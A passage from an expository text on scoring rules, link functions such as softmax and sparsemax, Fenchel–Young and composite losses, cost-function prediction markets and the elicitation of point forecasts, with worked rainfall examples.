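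So the same scores mean a 67% chance of rain under softmax and certain rain under sparsemax. Blondel and colleagues get links in between from a family of functions G, the negatives of the Tsallis entropies, with a parameter α that gives softmax at 1 and sparsemax at 2. At α = 1.5, (2, 1, 0) becomes (0.83, 0.17, 0). All of these links keep the outcomes in order, apart from ties at zero, but they assign different probabilities, so the scores don't determine a definite belief until someone names the link or the loss.

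The result also depends on which values of q are allowed. If the three scores were for separate yes-or-no events, each entry of q would have to be between 0 and 1, but the entries wouldn't have to add up to 1. Using negative entropy for each event then applies the logistic function to each score separately, which gives (0.88, 0.73, 0.50). These numbers add up to 2.11, so they can't be a distribution over exclusive outcomes.

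### Adding a constant and changing the scale

Adding 5 to every score raises x·q by 5 for every distribution q, because the probabilities add up to one. G*(x) also rises by 5, and the best q stays the same. So only the differences between scores matter, and (7, 6, 5) gives the same distribution as (2, 1, 0) whichever G we use. This is not true if we divide each score by the sum, which turns (2, 1, 0) into (0.67, 0.33, 0) but (7, 6, 5) into (0.39, 0.33, 0.28). With two outcomes, we can subtract the second score from both to get (d, 0), where d is the difference between the scores. Softmax then gives the first outcome a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is the logistic function again.

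Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the distribution. Practitioners usually describe this as dividing the scores by a temperature t, which has the same effect as multiplying G by t.

| Temperature | Scores after dividing | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (4, 2, 0) | (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.506, 0.307, 0.186) | (0.750, 0.250, 0) |
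| 3 | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.448, 0.321, 0.230) | (0.667, 0.333, 0) |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.25, 0) | (0.419, 0.326, 0.254) | (0.583, 0.333, 0.083) |

Lower temperatures move probability towards the top outcome, and higher ones spread it more evenly. At a temperature of 3, sparsemax turns the scores (2, 1, 0) into the same distribution as dividing them by their sum. Someone who knows the link but not the temperature can't tell how confident the model is, though a builder can fit the temperature on held-out data.

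This makes the scale of G more important for raw scores than for reported probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel call two scoring rules equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that depends only on the outcome, since the same report is then best under both. Doubling the logarithmic rule therefore doesn't change which probabilities a forecaster should report. But if we double G and use the link from the new conjugate, the scores (2, 1, 0) give a 51% chance of rain instead of 67%.

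### A convex loss for the scores

Blondel and colleagues also build a loss from G. Let y be the vector with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, so y = (1, 0, 0) if it rains. The Fenchel–Young loss is

L(x, y) = G*(x) + G(y) − x·y.

In the example with the fee, this is the most we could have earned minus what we would have earned by putting all the probability on the outcome that occurred. It can't be negative, and if G is strictly convex, it is zero only when the distribution obtained from x is y.

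The loss is convex in the raw scores. For any fixed q, x·q − G(q) is a linear function of x. G* is the supremum of these functions over all q, so it is convex, and the rest of the loss is a constant plus a linear term. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025), which uses the loss to infer a decision-maker's objective from her choices, gives the same argument. Blondel and colleagues note that the loss is convex even if G is not.

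The slopes of the loss are q − y, where q is the distribution obtained from x. If the model gives scores of (2, 1, 0), the link is softmax, and the day is sunny, the slopes are (0.665, 0.245, −0.910). A downhill step therefore lowers the scores for rain and cloud and raises the score for sun.

With negative entropy, the loss is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores, minus the score of the outcome that occurred. This is the multiclass logistic loss, which equals the logarithmic rule applied to the softmax distribution. Half the squared length gives the sparsemax loss. The table shows both for the scores (2, 1, 0).

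| Outcome | Logistic loss | Sparsemax loss | Half the Brier loss of (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Sun | 2.41 | 2 | 1 |

The last column applies a proper rule to the sparsemax distribution. Half the Brier loss is the Bregman divergence of this G, and Blondel and colleagues prove that a Fenchel–Young loss is never smaller than the corresponding divergence. In this example, the two differ on a sunny day. The difference matters for fitting. If the scores were (20, 10, 0), half the Brier loss on a sunny day would still be 1, but its slope would be zero, so an algorithm that follows the slope would have no direction to move in. The sparsemax loss would be 20, with slopes of (1, 0, −1).

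On a rainy day the sparsemax loss is zero whenever the score for rain is at least 1 above the others. Blondel and colleagues call this required lead a separation margin. Logistic loss has no margin because it is always positive. When G is a sum of identical, separate terms for the outcomes, Blondel and colleagues show that the loss has a margin exactly when the link can produce every distribution, including those with zeros. For the Tsallis family the margin is 1/(α − 1), so α = 1.5 requires a lead of 2. However, sparsemax can give an outcome zero probability, and the logarithmic rule assigns an infinite loss if that outcome occurs, so sparsemax is a poor choice for a model that will later be scored by that rule.

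### What the best scores recover

Suppose the outcomes occur with frequencies p. Averaging the slopes q − y over the outcomes gives q − p, so the expected Fenchel–Young loss is smallest where q = p. If G is strictly convex and the model can produce any scores it needs, a successful fit recovers the true distribution. But a reader has to convert the scores to probabilities with the link that belongs to the loss.

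For example, suppose the true frequencies are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). A model fitted with logistic loss gives scores of (2, 1, 0), and one fitted with sparsemax loss gives (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), each up to an added constant. Applying softmax to the second model's scores gives (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), which nearly triples the chance of sun. Applying sparsemax to the first model's scores makes rain certain. Both models fit the frequencies perfectly, so the errors come entirely from using the wrong link.

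Softmax cannot produce a probability of exactly zero from finite scores. If the frequencies are (0.75, 0.25, 0), fitting with logistic loss therefore keeps lowering the score for sun without ever reaching them. Sparsemax gives this distribution with scores of (0.75, 0.25, 0). Any lower score for sun would also work, so the distribution determines the scores less tightly than it does under softmax.

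If G is not strictly convex, the scores can lose almost all information about the frequencies. Setting G to zero gives the perceptron loss, which is the top score minus the score of the outcome that occurred. With the frequencies (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), scores of (2, 1, 0) have an expected loss of 0.42, but scores of (0, 0, 0) have a loss of zero whichever outcome occurs. Equal scores are the best choice for any frequencies as long as all three outcomes are possible. If one outcome never occurs, its score can be lower than the others. The best scores can therefore show which outcomes are impossible, but not how likely the rest are.

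Recovery can also be partial when a model has fewer scores than there are combinations of outcomes. Suppose a model gives one score for rain on Saturday and another for rain on Sunday, and y records what happened on each day. Each day then has its own logistic loss, so the expected total loss depends only on the average of y, which gives the chance of rain on each day. In one climate, it rains on both days or neither, with equal probability. In another, each day has an independent 50% chance of rain. The scores that minimize the expected loss are (0, 0) in both climates, although the chance of a dry weekend is 50% in the first and 25% in the second.

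Blondel and colleagues discuss this problem for sequences, trees and other structured outputs, where the number of combinations can be very large. One solution is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that have the right average. For the weekend forecast, this means treating the days as independent, which gives a 25% chance of a dry weekend. That is correct in the second climate but not in the first. The scores are the same in both climates, so the extra information comes from the assumption about entropy.

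### Proper composite losses for several outcomes

We can also start with a proper rule and choose the link separately, as in the composite losses of the previous section. *Composite Multiclass Losses* (Williamson, Vernet and Reid, 2016) extends this to several outcomes. The link must now be an invertible map between distributions and score vectors. Softmax becomes invertible if we fix one score, such as by setting the score for sun to zero, because we can then no longer add a constant to every score. As with a single score, inverting the link then recovers the belief if the rule is strictly proper.

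With several outcomes, a report can differ from a belief in many directions. Williamson and colleagues show that a rule is proper exactly when, for every belief, the expected loss never falls as the report moves away from that belief along any straight line. Weighted averages of threshold rules produce every proper rule for a yes-or-no event, but they also found that no comparably small set of building blocks produces all the proper rules for three or more outcomes.

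A builder may instead have a loss on raw scores and want to know whether it comes from a proper rule and a link. Williamson and colleagues give a geometric condition for continuous losses. Each score vector produces a list of losses, one for each outcome. The loss has a strictly proper composite form if every list is best for exactly one belief and every belief has exactly one best list. The perceptron loss fails because equal scores are best for many beliefs. The sparsemax loss fails because many lists, including (0, 1, 2) and (0, 10, 20), are best for a forecaster who is certain of rain.

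When a continuous loss has a composite form, only one continuous proper rule can produce it. If no two score vectors give the same list of losses, the link is also unique. In that case, knowing the training loss is enough to convert the scores into probabilities.

Whether a composite loss is convex depends on the rule and the link together. Reid, Williamson and Sun (2012) derived the condition in *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses*, and the 2016 paper repeats it. The condition omits the last probability, since the others determine it. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of G, J the matrix of first derivatives of the link, and K = H·J⁻¹. The slopes of the loss are then (q − y)·K, with the last entry of q − y also omitted. The curvature of the loss is the sum of a part from the change in q, which is never negative in any direction, and a part from the change in K,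 which can have either sign. The loss is convex exactly when this sum is never negative in any direction, for every outcome and every q. With two outcomes, this reduces to the pair of inequalities in the previous section, which come from Reid and Williamson's *Composite Binary Losses* (2009).

The Brier rule with softmax fails this test. On a sunny day, moving the scores in a straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (8, 4, 0) raises the Brier loss from 0.67 to 1.96. A convex loss would be at most 1.32 at the midpoint, (4, 2, 0), but the Brier loss there is 1.73. Logistic loss passes. It rises from 1.10 to 8.02 along the same line, and its midpoint value of 4.14 is below the average of those two losses.

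The canonical link, now the gradient of G, still guarantees a convex loss. J then equals H, so K is the identity matrix and the slopes reduce to q − y, as they do for a Fenchel–Young loss. For negative entropy, the canonical link is the inverse of softmax.

For half the Brier rule, however, the canonical link again restricts the scores, because the difference between two scores equals the difference between their probabilities, which can't be more than 1. Scores of (2, 1, 0) are out of range because the score for rain is 2 higher than the score for sun. The sparsemax loss accepts any scores and uses the distribution closest to them, but its link is no longer invertible. *Eliciting Private Information from Selfish Agents* (Frongillo, 2013) relates distributions obtained from scores in this way to scoring rules, Bregman divergences and prediction markets.

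A builder can also change the link while keeping the proper rule. Reid and colleagues kept the logarithmic rule and mixed softmax with a second link. The second link shifts the scores to sum to zero, gives each shifted score v a weight of 1/(1 − v), and divides each weight by the total. For scores of (0.5, 0, −0.5), softmax gives (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) and the second link gives (0.55, 0.27, 0.18). An equal mixture gives (0.53, 0.29, 0.18).

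They compared five mixtures of the two links, from all softmax to all of the second link, using boosting, which builds a model by adding many simple ones. They trained on 4,800 points from three artificial clusters and tested on another 1,200. They concluded that the link can significantly affect how quickly and how robustly the model learns, but one algorithm on one artificial data set is weak evidence about which link to use elsewhere. They also caution that the proper rule fixes the lowest possible loss only if the model can choose its distribution freely in every situation. Otherwise, the link can change how low the loss can go, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

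## Prediction markets in which a position is a vector of real numbers

A weather model's raw scores of (2, 1, 0) become probabilities only after someone chooses a link function to convert them. In a prediction market, the same three numbers can be the quantities a trader buys: two tickets that each pay a dollar if it rains, one that pays a dollar if it is cloudy, and none that pay if it is sunny. The trader never states a probability, because the market's pricing formula serves as the link function.

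### Scoring rules as menus of bets

Suppose a payer offers a forecaster a dollar minus her Brier loss on whether it rains. He could ask her for a probability, or he could give her a table of possible payments, where each row lists what she gets if it rains and if it doesn't, and let her pick a row.

| Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment (belief 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
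| 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |

In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert treat every scoring rule as a menu of this kind. The forecaster chooses from a set of payoffs and need not think of herself as holding a probability. A risk-neutral forecaster picks the second row if her probability of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8. A menu with a row for every report from 0 to 1 would narrow that range to a single number.

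The inference from a forecaster's row to her probability depends on her attitude to risk. Chambers and colleagues prove that if the rule is continuous and strictly proper, a risk-averse forecaster also has exactly one best row, but it may correspond to a probability other than her own. They construct rules that keep this error as small as the payer likes, provided he knows an upper limit on her risk aversion.

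### Trading with a cost function

A prediction market offers such menus to many people in turn. So that everyone has someone to trade with, the organiser can run an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The program records the net number of each ticket it has sold in a share vector q and sets prices using a convex cost function C. A trader who moves the share vector from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q), or receives money if that is negative. For a very small purchase, the price per ticket is the slope of C as the number of that ticket sold increases, so the prices together form the gradient of C.

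The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known market maker of this kind, whose cost function for three outcomes is

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + e^(q₃/b)).

The positive number b is the liquidity. When b is 1, C is the convex conjugate that gave softmax, so the prices are the softmax of the share vector. The market opens at (0, 0, 0), where every price is one third. A trader who buys the bundle (2, 1, 0) pays 2.408 − 1.099 = 1.309.

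| Outcome | Tickets pay | Gain after cost | Price before | Price after | ln(after/before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2 | 0.691 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| Cloud | 1 | −0.309 | 0.333 | 0.245 | −0.309 |
| Sun | 0 | −1.309 | 0.333 | 0.090 | −1.309 |

Under each outcome, her gain equals the logarithmic score of the distribution (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) minus that of a uniform forecast. If that distribution is her belief, she expects to gain 0.27. She would expect to gain 0.21 from half the bundle and 0.11 from twice the bundle. Her expected gain is highest if she stops trading when each price equals her probability, because before that point some ticket is priced too low or too high by her beliefs.

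Splitting the order does not change its total cost. Two rain tickets cost 1.141, and a cloud ticket bought afterwards costs 0.168. If the cloud ticket is bought first, it costs 0.453 and the rain tickets cost 0.856. The total is 1.309 either way. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, prove that this requirement, called path independence, alone implies that the costs of all bundles come from some function C.

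### What convexity does

Path independence does not make C convex, so Abernethy and colleagues add the condition that buying the same bundle a second time never costs less than buying it the first time. They note that this is equivalent to requiring that no trader can expect a profit both from buying a bundle and from selling it.

If C is not convex, a trader can expect to profit by moving the price away from her own belief. Suppose a market in a single ticket on rain sets the price at 0.5 when the net number sold is zero. The price falls by 0.2 per ticket sold until one ticket is out, then rises by 0.2 per ticket, with the mirror image on the selling side. C is then smooth but not convex. A trader who believes that rain has probability 0.5 can expect to gain 0.10 by either buying one ticket for 0.40 or selling one for 0.60. If the market allows her only one ticket, she moves the price to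 0.3 or 0.7, even though it already matched her belief.

With no limit on her order, she would either buy two tickets or sell two, and both trades end at a price of 0.5. But the direction of her trade still doesn't show whether she thought the ticket was cheap. No trader, whatever her belief, would stop at the opening position, so the opening price of 0.5 can't be read as anyone's forecast. Under a convex C, by contrast, a risk-neutral trader moves the price of a single ticket towards her belief and never past it.

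### Prices that add up to one

Convexity alone does not turn prices into probabilities. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, show that the prices form a distribution exactly when C has slopes, never falls as the number of tickets grows, and satisfies the shift condition

C(q + (k, k, k)) = C(q) + k.

A bundle of one ticket on each outcome always pays a dollar, and the shift condition sets its price at a dollar. The prices therefore determine the share vector at best up to an added constant, as with the raw scores in the previous section.

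A market can elicit beliefs without this condition. One cost function in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) is ½(q₁² + q₂² + q₃²), whose prices equal the share vector. If the market opens at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), a trader with belief p maximizes her expected profit by moving the share vector to p. But a careless trader can move it to (2, 1, 0), where a rain ticket costs $2 and pays at most $1. The next trader can then sell one rain ticket and one cloud ticket for a total of $2 and owe at most $1.

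Her sale takes the share vector to (1, 0, 0), which is the sparsemax distribution for (2, 1, 0). The careless trader pays for her certain profit, because he spent $2.33 on a position that returns at most $1.67. Abernethy and colleagues prove in general that whenever the prices leave the set of possible beliefs, someone can make a guaranteed profit of at least the Bregman divergence back to the set. They also prove that these profits don't raise the limit on the market maker's losses, as long as the opening prices were inside the set.

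### Prices that cover every belief

For tickets on exclusive outcomes, the possible beliefs are the mixtures of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Securities with other payoffs work the same way: list the payoffs under each outcome and take all mixtures of the lists, which form their convex hull. Abernethy and colleagues prove that under their conditions the gradients of C must fill this hull and go nowhere outside it. (The logarithmic market maker reaches a price of exactly 0 or 1 only in the limit of infinitely many tickets.)

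If the possible prices don't cover the whole hull, the market maker can lose without limit. Suppose it never charges more than 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A trader who is sure of rain will buy as many as she can, and if it does rain, the market maker loses at least 10 cents on each. Covering more than the hull is safer, as the quadratic example showed, and sometimes it is the only practical choice. For a race with many horses, a market might sell tickets on every pair, such as one that pays a dollar if A beats B. Computing the exact hull is then intractable, so Abernethy and colleagues use a larger set defined by a few simple constraints and leave traders to correct prices that fall outside the hull.

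### Liquidity and the market maker's loss

The organiser of a logarithmic market may lose money in exchange for the information it collects. Her loss is b times the logarithm of the winning ticket's final price divided by its opening price. With n outcomes, the opening prices are 1/n and no final price exceeds 1, so she can lose at most b ln n. For three outcomes and b = 1, the limit is $1.10. After the single purchase of (2, 1, 0), she loses 69 cents if it rains and makes $1.31 if it is sunny. For other cost functions, the limit is the largest value of the conjugate of C at any outcome minus the conjugate's smallest value.

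The liquidity parameter b is the same as the temperature in the previous section. With b = 2, a trader who wants prices of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) has to buy (4, 2, 0), rather than the (2, 1, 0) needed with b = 1.

When traders must trade whole tickets, more liquidity gives more precise information. At the opening position with b = 1, a rain ticket costs 0.453 to buy and sells for 0.237. A trader who can trade only one whole ticket will stay out if her probability of rain is between those numbers. With b = 10, the range narrows to 0.322–0.345, but the market maker's worst-case loss grows from $1.10 to $10.99. Abernethy and colleagues show that every market maker in their framework faces a trade-off of this kind.

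### Market scoring rules

In Hanson's original mechanism, the market displays a distribution, and each trader may replace it with another instead of buying tickets. She receives the score of her distribution minus the score of the one she replaced, so in effect she pays the previous trader's score. Since she can't change that earlier score, she does best under a strictly proper rule by entering her own belief.

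Suppose a second trader changes the forecast from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Under the logarithmic rule, she loses 0.286 if it rains, gains 0.204 if it is cloudy and gains 0.798 if it is sunny. If it rains, the first trader gains 0.691, so the organiser pays a net 0.405. However many people trade, the organiser's net payment is the score of the last forecast minus the score of the market's starting forecast.

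Chen and Vaughan prove that market scoring rules and markets with convex cost functions are equivalent. The convex function G that generates the scoring rule and the cost function C are conjugates of each other, and a trader who makes the same price change in either market receives the same gain under every outcome. So a model can submit raw quantities to the cost-function market or probabilities to the market scoring rule and receive the same payoff.

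### The connection with online learning

Chen and Vaughan also match these markets with a family of learning algorithms. In the problem of learning from expert advice, an algorithm divides its weight among several experts in each round, and then each expert incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. An algorithm that puts all its weight on the expert with the lowest total loss so far can do badly. If two experts' losses are (½, 0) in the first round and then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0), this algorithm loses 1 in every round after the first.

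Regularisation makes the weights more stable. The algorithm chooses the weights w that minimise w·L + R(w)/η, where L lists the experts' losses so far, R is a convex regulariser and η is the learning rate. The market's prices solve the same problem, with −L as the share vector and 1/η as the liquidity. Buying tickets on rain therefore changes the prices in the same way that a good round for the rain expert changes the weights. If R is negative entropy and η is 1, experts with total losses of 0, 1 and 2 receive weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

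A limit on the market maker's loss becomes a limit on the regret of the matching learning algorithm. For the logarithmic market, that algorithm is Weighted Majority, whose regret after T rounds with N experts is at most ηT + (ln N)/η. With three experts, 10,000 rounds and the best η, this bound is about 210, or 0.021 per round, even if an adversary picks the losses. But the bound is only relative to the best expert, and it does not ensure that market prices are close to the true probabilities if the traders know little.

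### Traders who stop short of their beliefs

Inferring a trader's belief from her trade requires assuming that she is risk-neutral, that she does not learn from the market's prices, and that her budget does not constrain her. In *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014) list these assumptions and then relax them.

To model risk aversion, they consider a trader whose utility from wealth w is −e^(−aw)/a, where a larger a means more aversion. In a logarithmic market with b = 1, she moves the share vector only 1/(1 + a) of the way to the one that matches her belief. If a is 1 and her belief is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), she buys (1, 0.5, 0) and stops at prices of (0.506, 0.307, 0.186). A risk-neutral trader whose belief matched those prices would make the same purchase. Applied to the logarithmic rule, the general formula in *Dual Scoring* for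 a forecaster with this utility gives the same result.

Raising the liquidity b makes this worse, because the fraction becomes 1/(1 + ab). With b = 10, the same trader covers only about a tenth of the distance. An organiser who raises b to learn more from whole-ticket trades therefore learns less from cautious traders.

Existing holdings also distort trades. Abernethy and colleagues prove that a trader with this utility who already holds a bundle behaves like one with no holdings and a different belief. Suppose she thinks the three outcomes equally likely, has a = 1 and has earlier sold one rain ticket. If the prices are now one third each, they match her beliefs, but she still buys half a rain ticket to reduce her exposure, which raises the price of rain to 0.45. An observer would need to know her holdings and her attitude to risk to tell that her trade reflects no new information about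 the weather.

The second assumption affects what the closing price means. If every trader is risk-neutral and ignores the current prices, each one moves them to her own belief, and the market closes at the last trader's belief. Suppose instead that each trader has a private sample of the same size and treats the current price as the average of all earlier samples. If the price is 0.60 after four traders and the fifth trader's sample averages 0.70, she moves the price to 0.62. The closing price is then the average of all the traders' samples. To weight the current price correctly, each trader must know how many came before her, so Abernethy and colleagues recommend that the market publish the number of trades.

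### Securities that pay a real number

A security can pay an amount that varies with the outcome, rather than a fixed dollar. Abernethy and colleagues describe a market on where a falling satellite will land, with each point on the globe given by three coordinates between −1 and 1. Three securities each pay one dollar plus one of the coordinates. Their prices show the expected landing point, even though the satellite could land in infinitely many places, but nothing else about the distribution. A trader who thinks the satellite will hit one of the two poles, with equal chances, sets all three prices at a dollar, and so does one who thinks every place is equally likely.

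Exponential families give a systematic way to build such markets. An exponential family is a set of distributions whose densities are proportional to e^(q·φ(x)), where φ(x) is a list of statistics of the outcome x, such as x and x², and the vector q is the natural parameter. Abernethy and colleagues make φ(x) the payoffs of the securities and use the cost function

C(q) = ln ∫ e^(q·φ(x)) dx,

the logarithm of the normalising constant. The gradient of this function is the average of φ(x) under the density, so the share vector is the natural parameter and the prices are the expected payoffs. With one ticket per outcome and a sum in place of the integral, it reduces to the logarithmic market maker.

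Suppose a security pays a dollar for each millimetre of rain. The outcome can't be negative, the density is exponential, and the cost function is −ln(−q), where q must be negative. At q = −0.2 the price is $5. A trader who expects 10 millimetres buys a tenth of a share, which raises q to −0.1 and the price to $10. She pays 69 cents and expects to receive a dollar.

Traders who expect 10 millimetres all make the same trade, whatever the rest of their distributions. The market's exponential density gives a 13.5% chance of more than 20 millimetres, but even a trader who is certain of exactly 10 would leave that density unchanged. As in the previous section's weekend forecast, the traders supply only the mean, and the rest of the distribution comes from assuming maximum entropy.

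In a market with two securities that pay x and x², the share vector (q₁, q₂) represents a normal distribution with mean −q₁/(2q₂) and variance −1/(2q₂). The second number must be negative, because a vector such as (2, 1) would give a density with an infinite integral and therefore an infinite cost. *Prediction Markets, Exponential Families and Graphical Models*, by Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, gives the example of a trader who buys one share of the first security, which moves the share vector from (0, −½) to (1, −½). The mean rises from 0 to 1, the variance stays at 1, and the share pays her x. The cost is 50 cents by the paper's formula, although the paper prints it as a dollar.

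### A bounded loss on a continuous scale

The organiser of the rainfall market has no limit on her losses. After 100 millimetres of rain, she would pay $10 on a position she sold for 69 cents. Even for outcomes that have to lie between 0 and 1, for years no one found a market maker that could take bets on every interval of that range with a bounded loss.

The logarithmic market maker fails because its loss limit, b ln n, grows with the number of outcomes, n. If b is 1 and a trader buys many tickets on an interval of width 0.001 that turns out to contain the outcome, the market maker's loss approaches ln 1000, or 6.91. An interval a tenth as wide adds another 2.30, and since intervals can always be narrower, the loss has no upper bound. Xi Gao and Yiling Chen proved in 2010 that any reasonable market maker for this range has an unbounded loss if its prices must be represented by a density.

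Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan avoid the result in *Cost Function Market Makers for Measurable Spaces* by dropping the density requirement. A trader should be able to give the single point 0.5 a positive price by buying enough tickets on it, but a density gives every single point a price of zero. They prove that the loss is bounded if and only if the conjugate of C is bounded and the market's prices can come arbitrarily close to any belief, including certainty about one point.

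Simple choices of conjugate can satisfy the theory and still behave badly. A market whose conjugate is built from the cumulative distribution function opens with all its probability on one outcome. If the conjugate is instead the integral of the squared density, every point always has a price of zero, so a trader can collect free tickets on as many points as she can list.

Chen and colleagues consider distributions made of a density and some point masses. For each distribution, they take the expected payout on the tickets sold, subtract the sum of the squared point masses, and add the integral of the arctangent of the density. Their cost function is the largest value this total can reach. Before any trades, the uniform distribution, which has density 1, gives the largest value, so the cost function starts at arctan 1 = π/4 ≈ 0.785. If a trader buys three tickets on exactly 0.5, the largest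 value comes from putting all the probability on that point, and the cost function becomes 3 − 1 = 2. She pays the difference, 2 − 0.785 = 1.215, and collects 3 if the outcome is exactly 0.5.

The market maker's loss of 1.785 in that case is the worst possible. Whatever traders have bought, the distribution could always put all its mass on the point with the largest payout at a penalty of 1, so the cost function is never more than 1 below the largest payout. The cost function started at π/4, so the loss can't exceed 1 + π/4. Multiplying the conjugate by a constant scales this limit, as b does in the logarithmic market.

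### Exchanges without cash

Cryptocurrency exchanges use a similar mechanism called a constant-function market maker. It holds reserves of several assets and accepts any swap that leaves some function of the reserves unchanged. For Uniswap with two assets, that function is the square root of the product of the reserves. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023) prove that every such market maker with a concave, increasing function corresponds to a cost-function prediction market, and vice versa. Cash is unnecessary because a full set of tickets, one for each outcome, is worth exactly a dollar.

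Suppose the reserves are 10 tickets on rain and 10 on no rain. A trader who adds 10 no-rain tickets may take out 5 rain tickets, since 5 × 20 = 10 × 10. The implied probability of rain rises from 0.5 to 0.8. She gains 5 if it rains and loses 10 if it does not.

A scoring rule described earlier gives the same numbers. Frongillo and colleagues derive the proper scoring rule behind Uniswap, which is exponential loss with its scores relabelled as probabilities. The loss is √((1 − p)/p) if the event happens and √(p/(1 − p)) if it does not. With both losses multiplied by 10, moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the loss from 10 to 5 if it rains and raises it from 10 to 20 if it stays dry. Uniswap's designers wanted to help people swap assets, but anyone who trades rain tickets this way faces the incentives of a proper scoring rule.

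## Point values: which single numbers can be elicited

The price of a security that pays a dollar per millimetre of rain measures expected rainfall, because the payoff makes the mean the relevant summary of a trader's belief. A program that outputs only "3 millimetres" has no such payoff, so whether the number is a mean, a median or some other summary depends on the loss function its builder used to fit it.

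### One belief, several best reports

Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 0.6 to 0 millimetres, 0.1 to 1 millimetre and 0.3 to 10 millimetres. If her loss is the squared error, (x − y)², where x is her report and y is the outcome, her best report is the mean, 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.1. If her loss is the absolute error, |x − y|, her best report is the median, 0, because raising the report slightly above 0 increases her error with probability 0.6 and reduces it with probability 0.4. Her best report is much higher under losses that divide the error by the forecast.

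| Loss | Best report | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, (x − y)² | 3.1 | Mean |
| Absolute error, \|x − y\| | 0 | Median |
| Squared relative error, (x − y)²/x² | 9.7 | Mean of y² divided by mean of y |
| Relative error, \|x − y\|/x | 10 | Median after multiplying each probability by its outcome |

A property is any summary of a distribution, such as those in the last column. The linear rule from the first section is the absolute error for an outcome that is either 0 or 1. The median of such an outcome is also 0 or 1, which is why a forecaster who believed 0.7 did best by reporting 1.

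In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) shows how much this ambiguity can distort a comparison. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew how the values were generated and reported the true mean each day. Another always reported 5, and a third always reported 0.05. A fourth knew as much as the first but chose the best report for each loss function.

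| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best report for each loss | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Always reporting 0.05 beats reporting the true mean on two of the four losses, and always reporting 5 beats it on a third. Absolute percentage error, |x − y|/y, favours low forecasts because it elicits the median of a reweighted distribution, in which each probability is divided by its outcome and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A baker who expects to sell 10 loaves with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3 should forecast 2 under absolute percentage error. Yet in three of the four surveys of businesses and organisations that Gneiting collects, 44% to 52% of respondents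 used this loss.

He recommends either announcing the loss in advance or naming the property and using a loss that suits it. A loss is consistent for a property if reporting that property always minimises the expected loss, and strictly consistent if no other report does as well. A property is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent loss.

### Quantiles and expectiles

The median is the 0.5-quantile. More generally, an α-quantile splits the distribution so that the outcome falls below it with probability at most α and above it with probability at most 1 − α. The quantile loss, also known as the pinball loss, is

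α(y − x) if the report is too low, and (1 − α)(x − y) if it is too high.

With α = 0.9, each millimetre of underestimation adds nine times as much to the loss as a millimetre of overestimation, so the forecaster reports a high value. If she reports x, the slope of her expected loss is the probability that the outcome is at most x, minus α. She therefore raises x until that probability reaches α.

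Squaring the errors but keeping the unequal weights gives the expectile loss,

τ(y − x)² if the report is too low, and (1 − τ)(x − y)² if it is too high.

Its best report, the τ-expectile, balances the weighted average shortfall against the weighted average excess. At τ = 0.5 it is the mean.

| Level | Quantile | Expectile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 4.51 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.97 |

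Quantiles depend only on how much probability lies on each side of them, while expectiles also depend on how far away it lies. If the wettest outcome were 20 millimetres instead of 10, the 0.65-quantile would still be 1, but the mean would rise from 3.1 to 6.1. Quantiles can also have more than one value. At α = 0.6, every report from 0 to 1 is equally good. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) notes that this happens only where the cumulative distribution is flat at the chosen level, so a quantile is typically a single number.

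The Huber loss is a compromise that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For the rainfall belief, switching from quadratic to linear at an error of 1 millimetre gives a best report of 0.57, and switching at 5 millimetres gives 2.29. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) derives a general form for the losses consistent with such compromises, with the losses for quantiles and expectiles as its two edge cases. A report of 2.29 from a model fitted with a Huber loss is therefore neither a mean nor a median, and a reader needs the switching point to interpret it.

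### Why level sets must be convex

Not every property has a strictly consistent loss. To see why, take two distributions that share a value t of some property, and suppose a loss elicits that property. Under each distribution, t is then the only best report. If we mix the distributions with weights 1 − c and c, the expected loss of any report x is

(1 − c) × (expected loss under the first) + c × (expected loss under the second).

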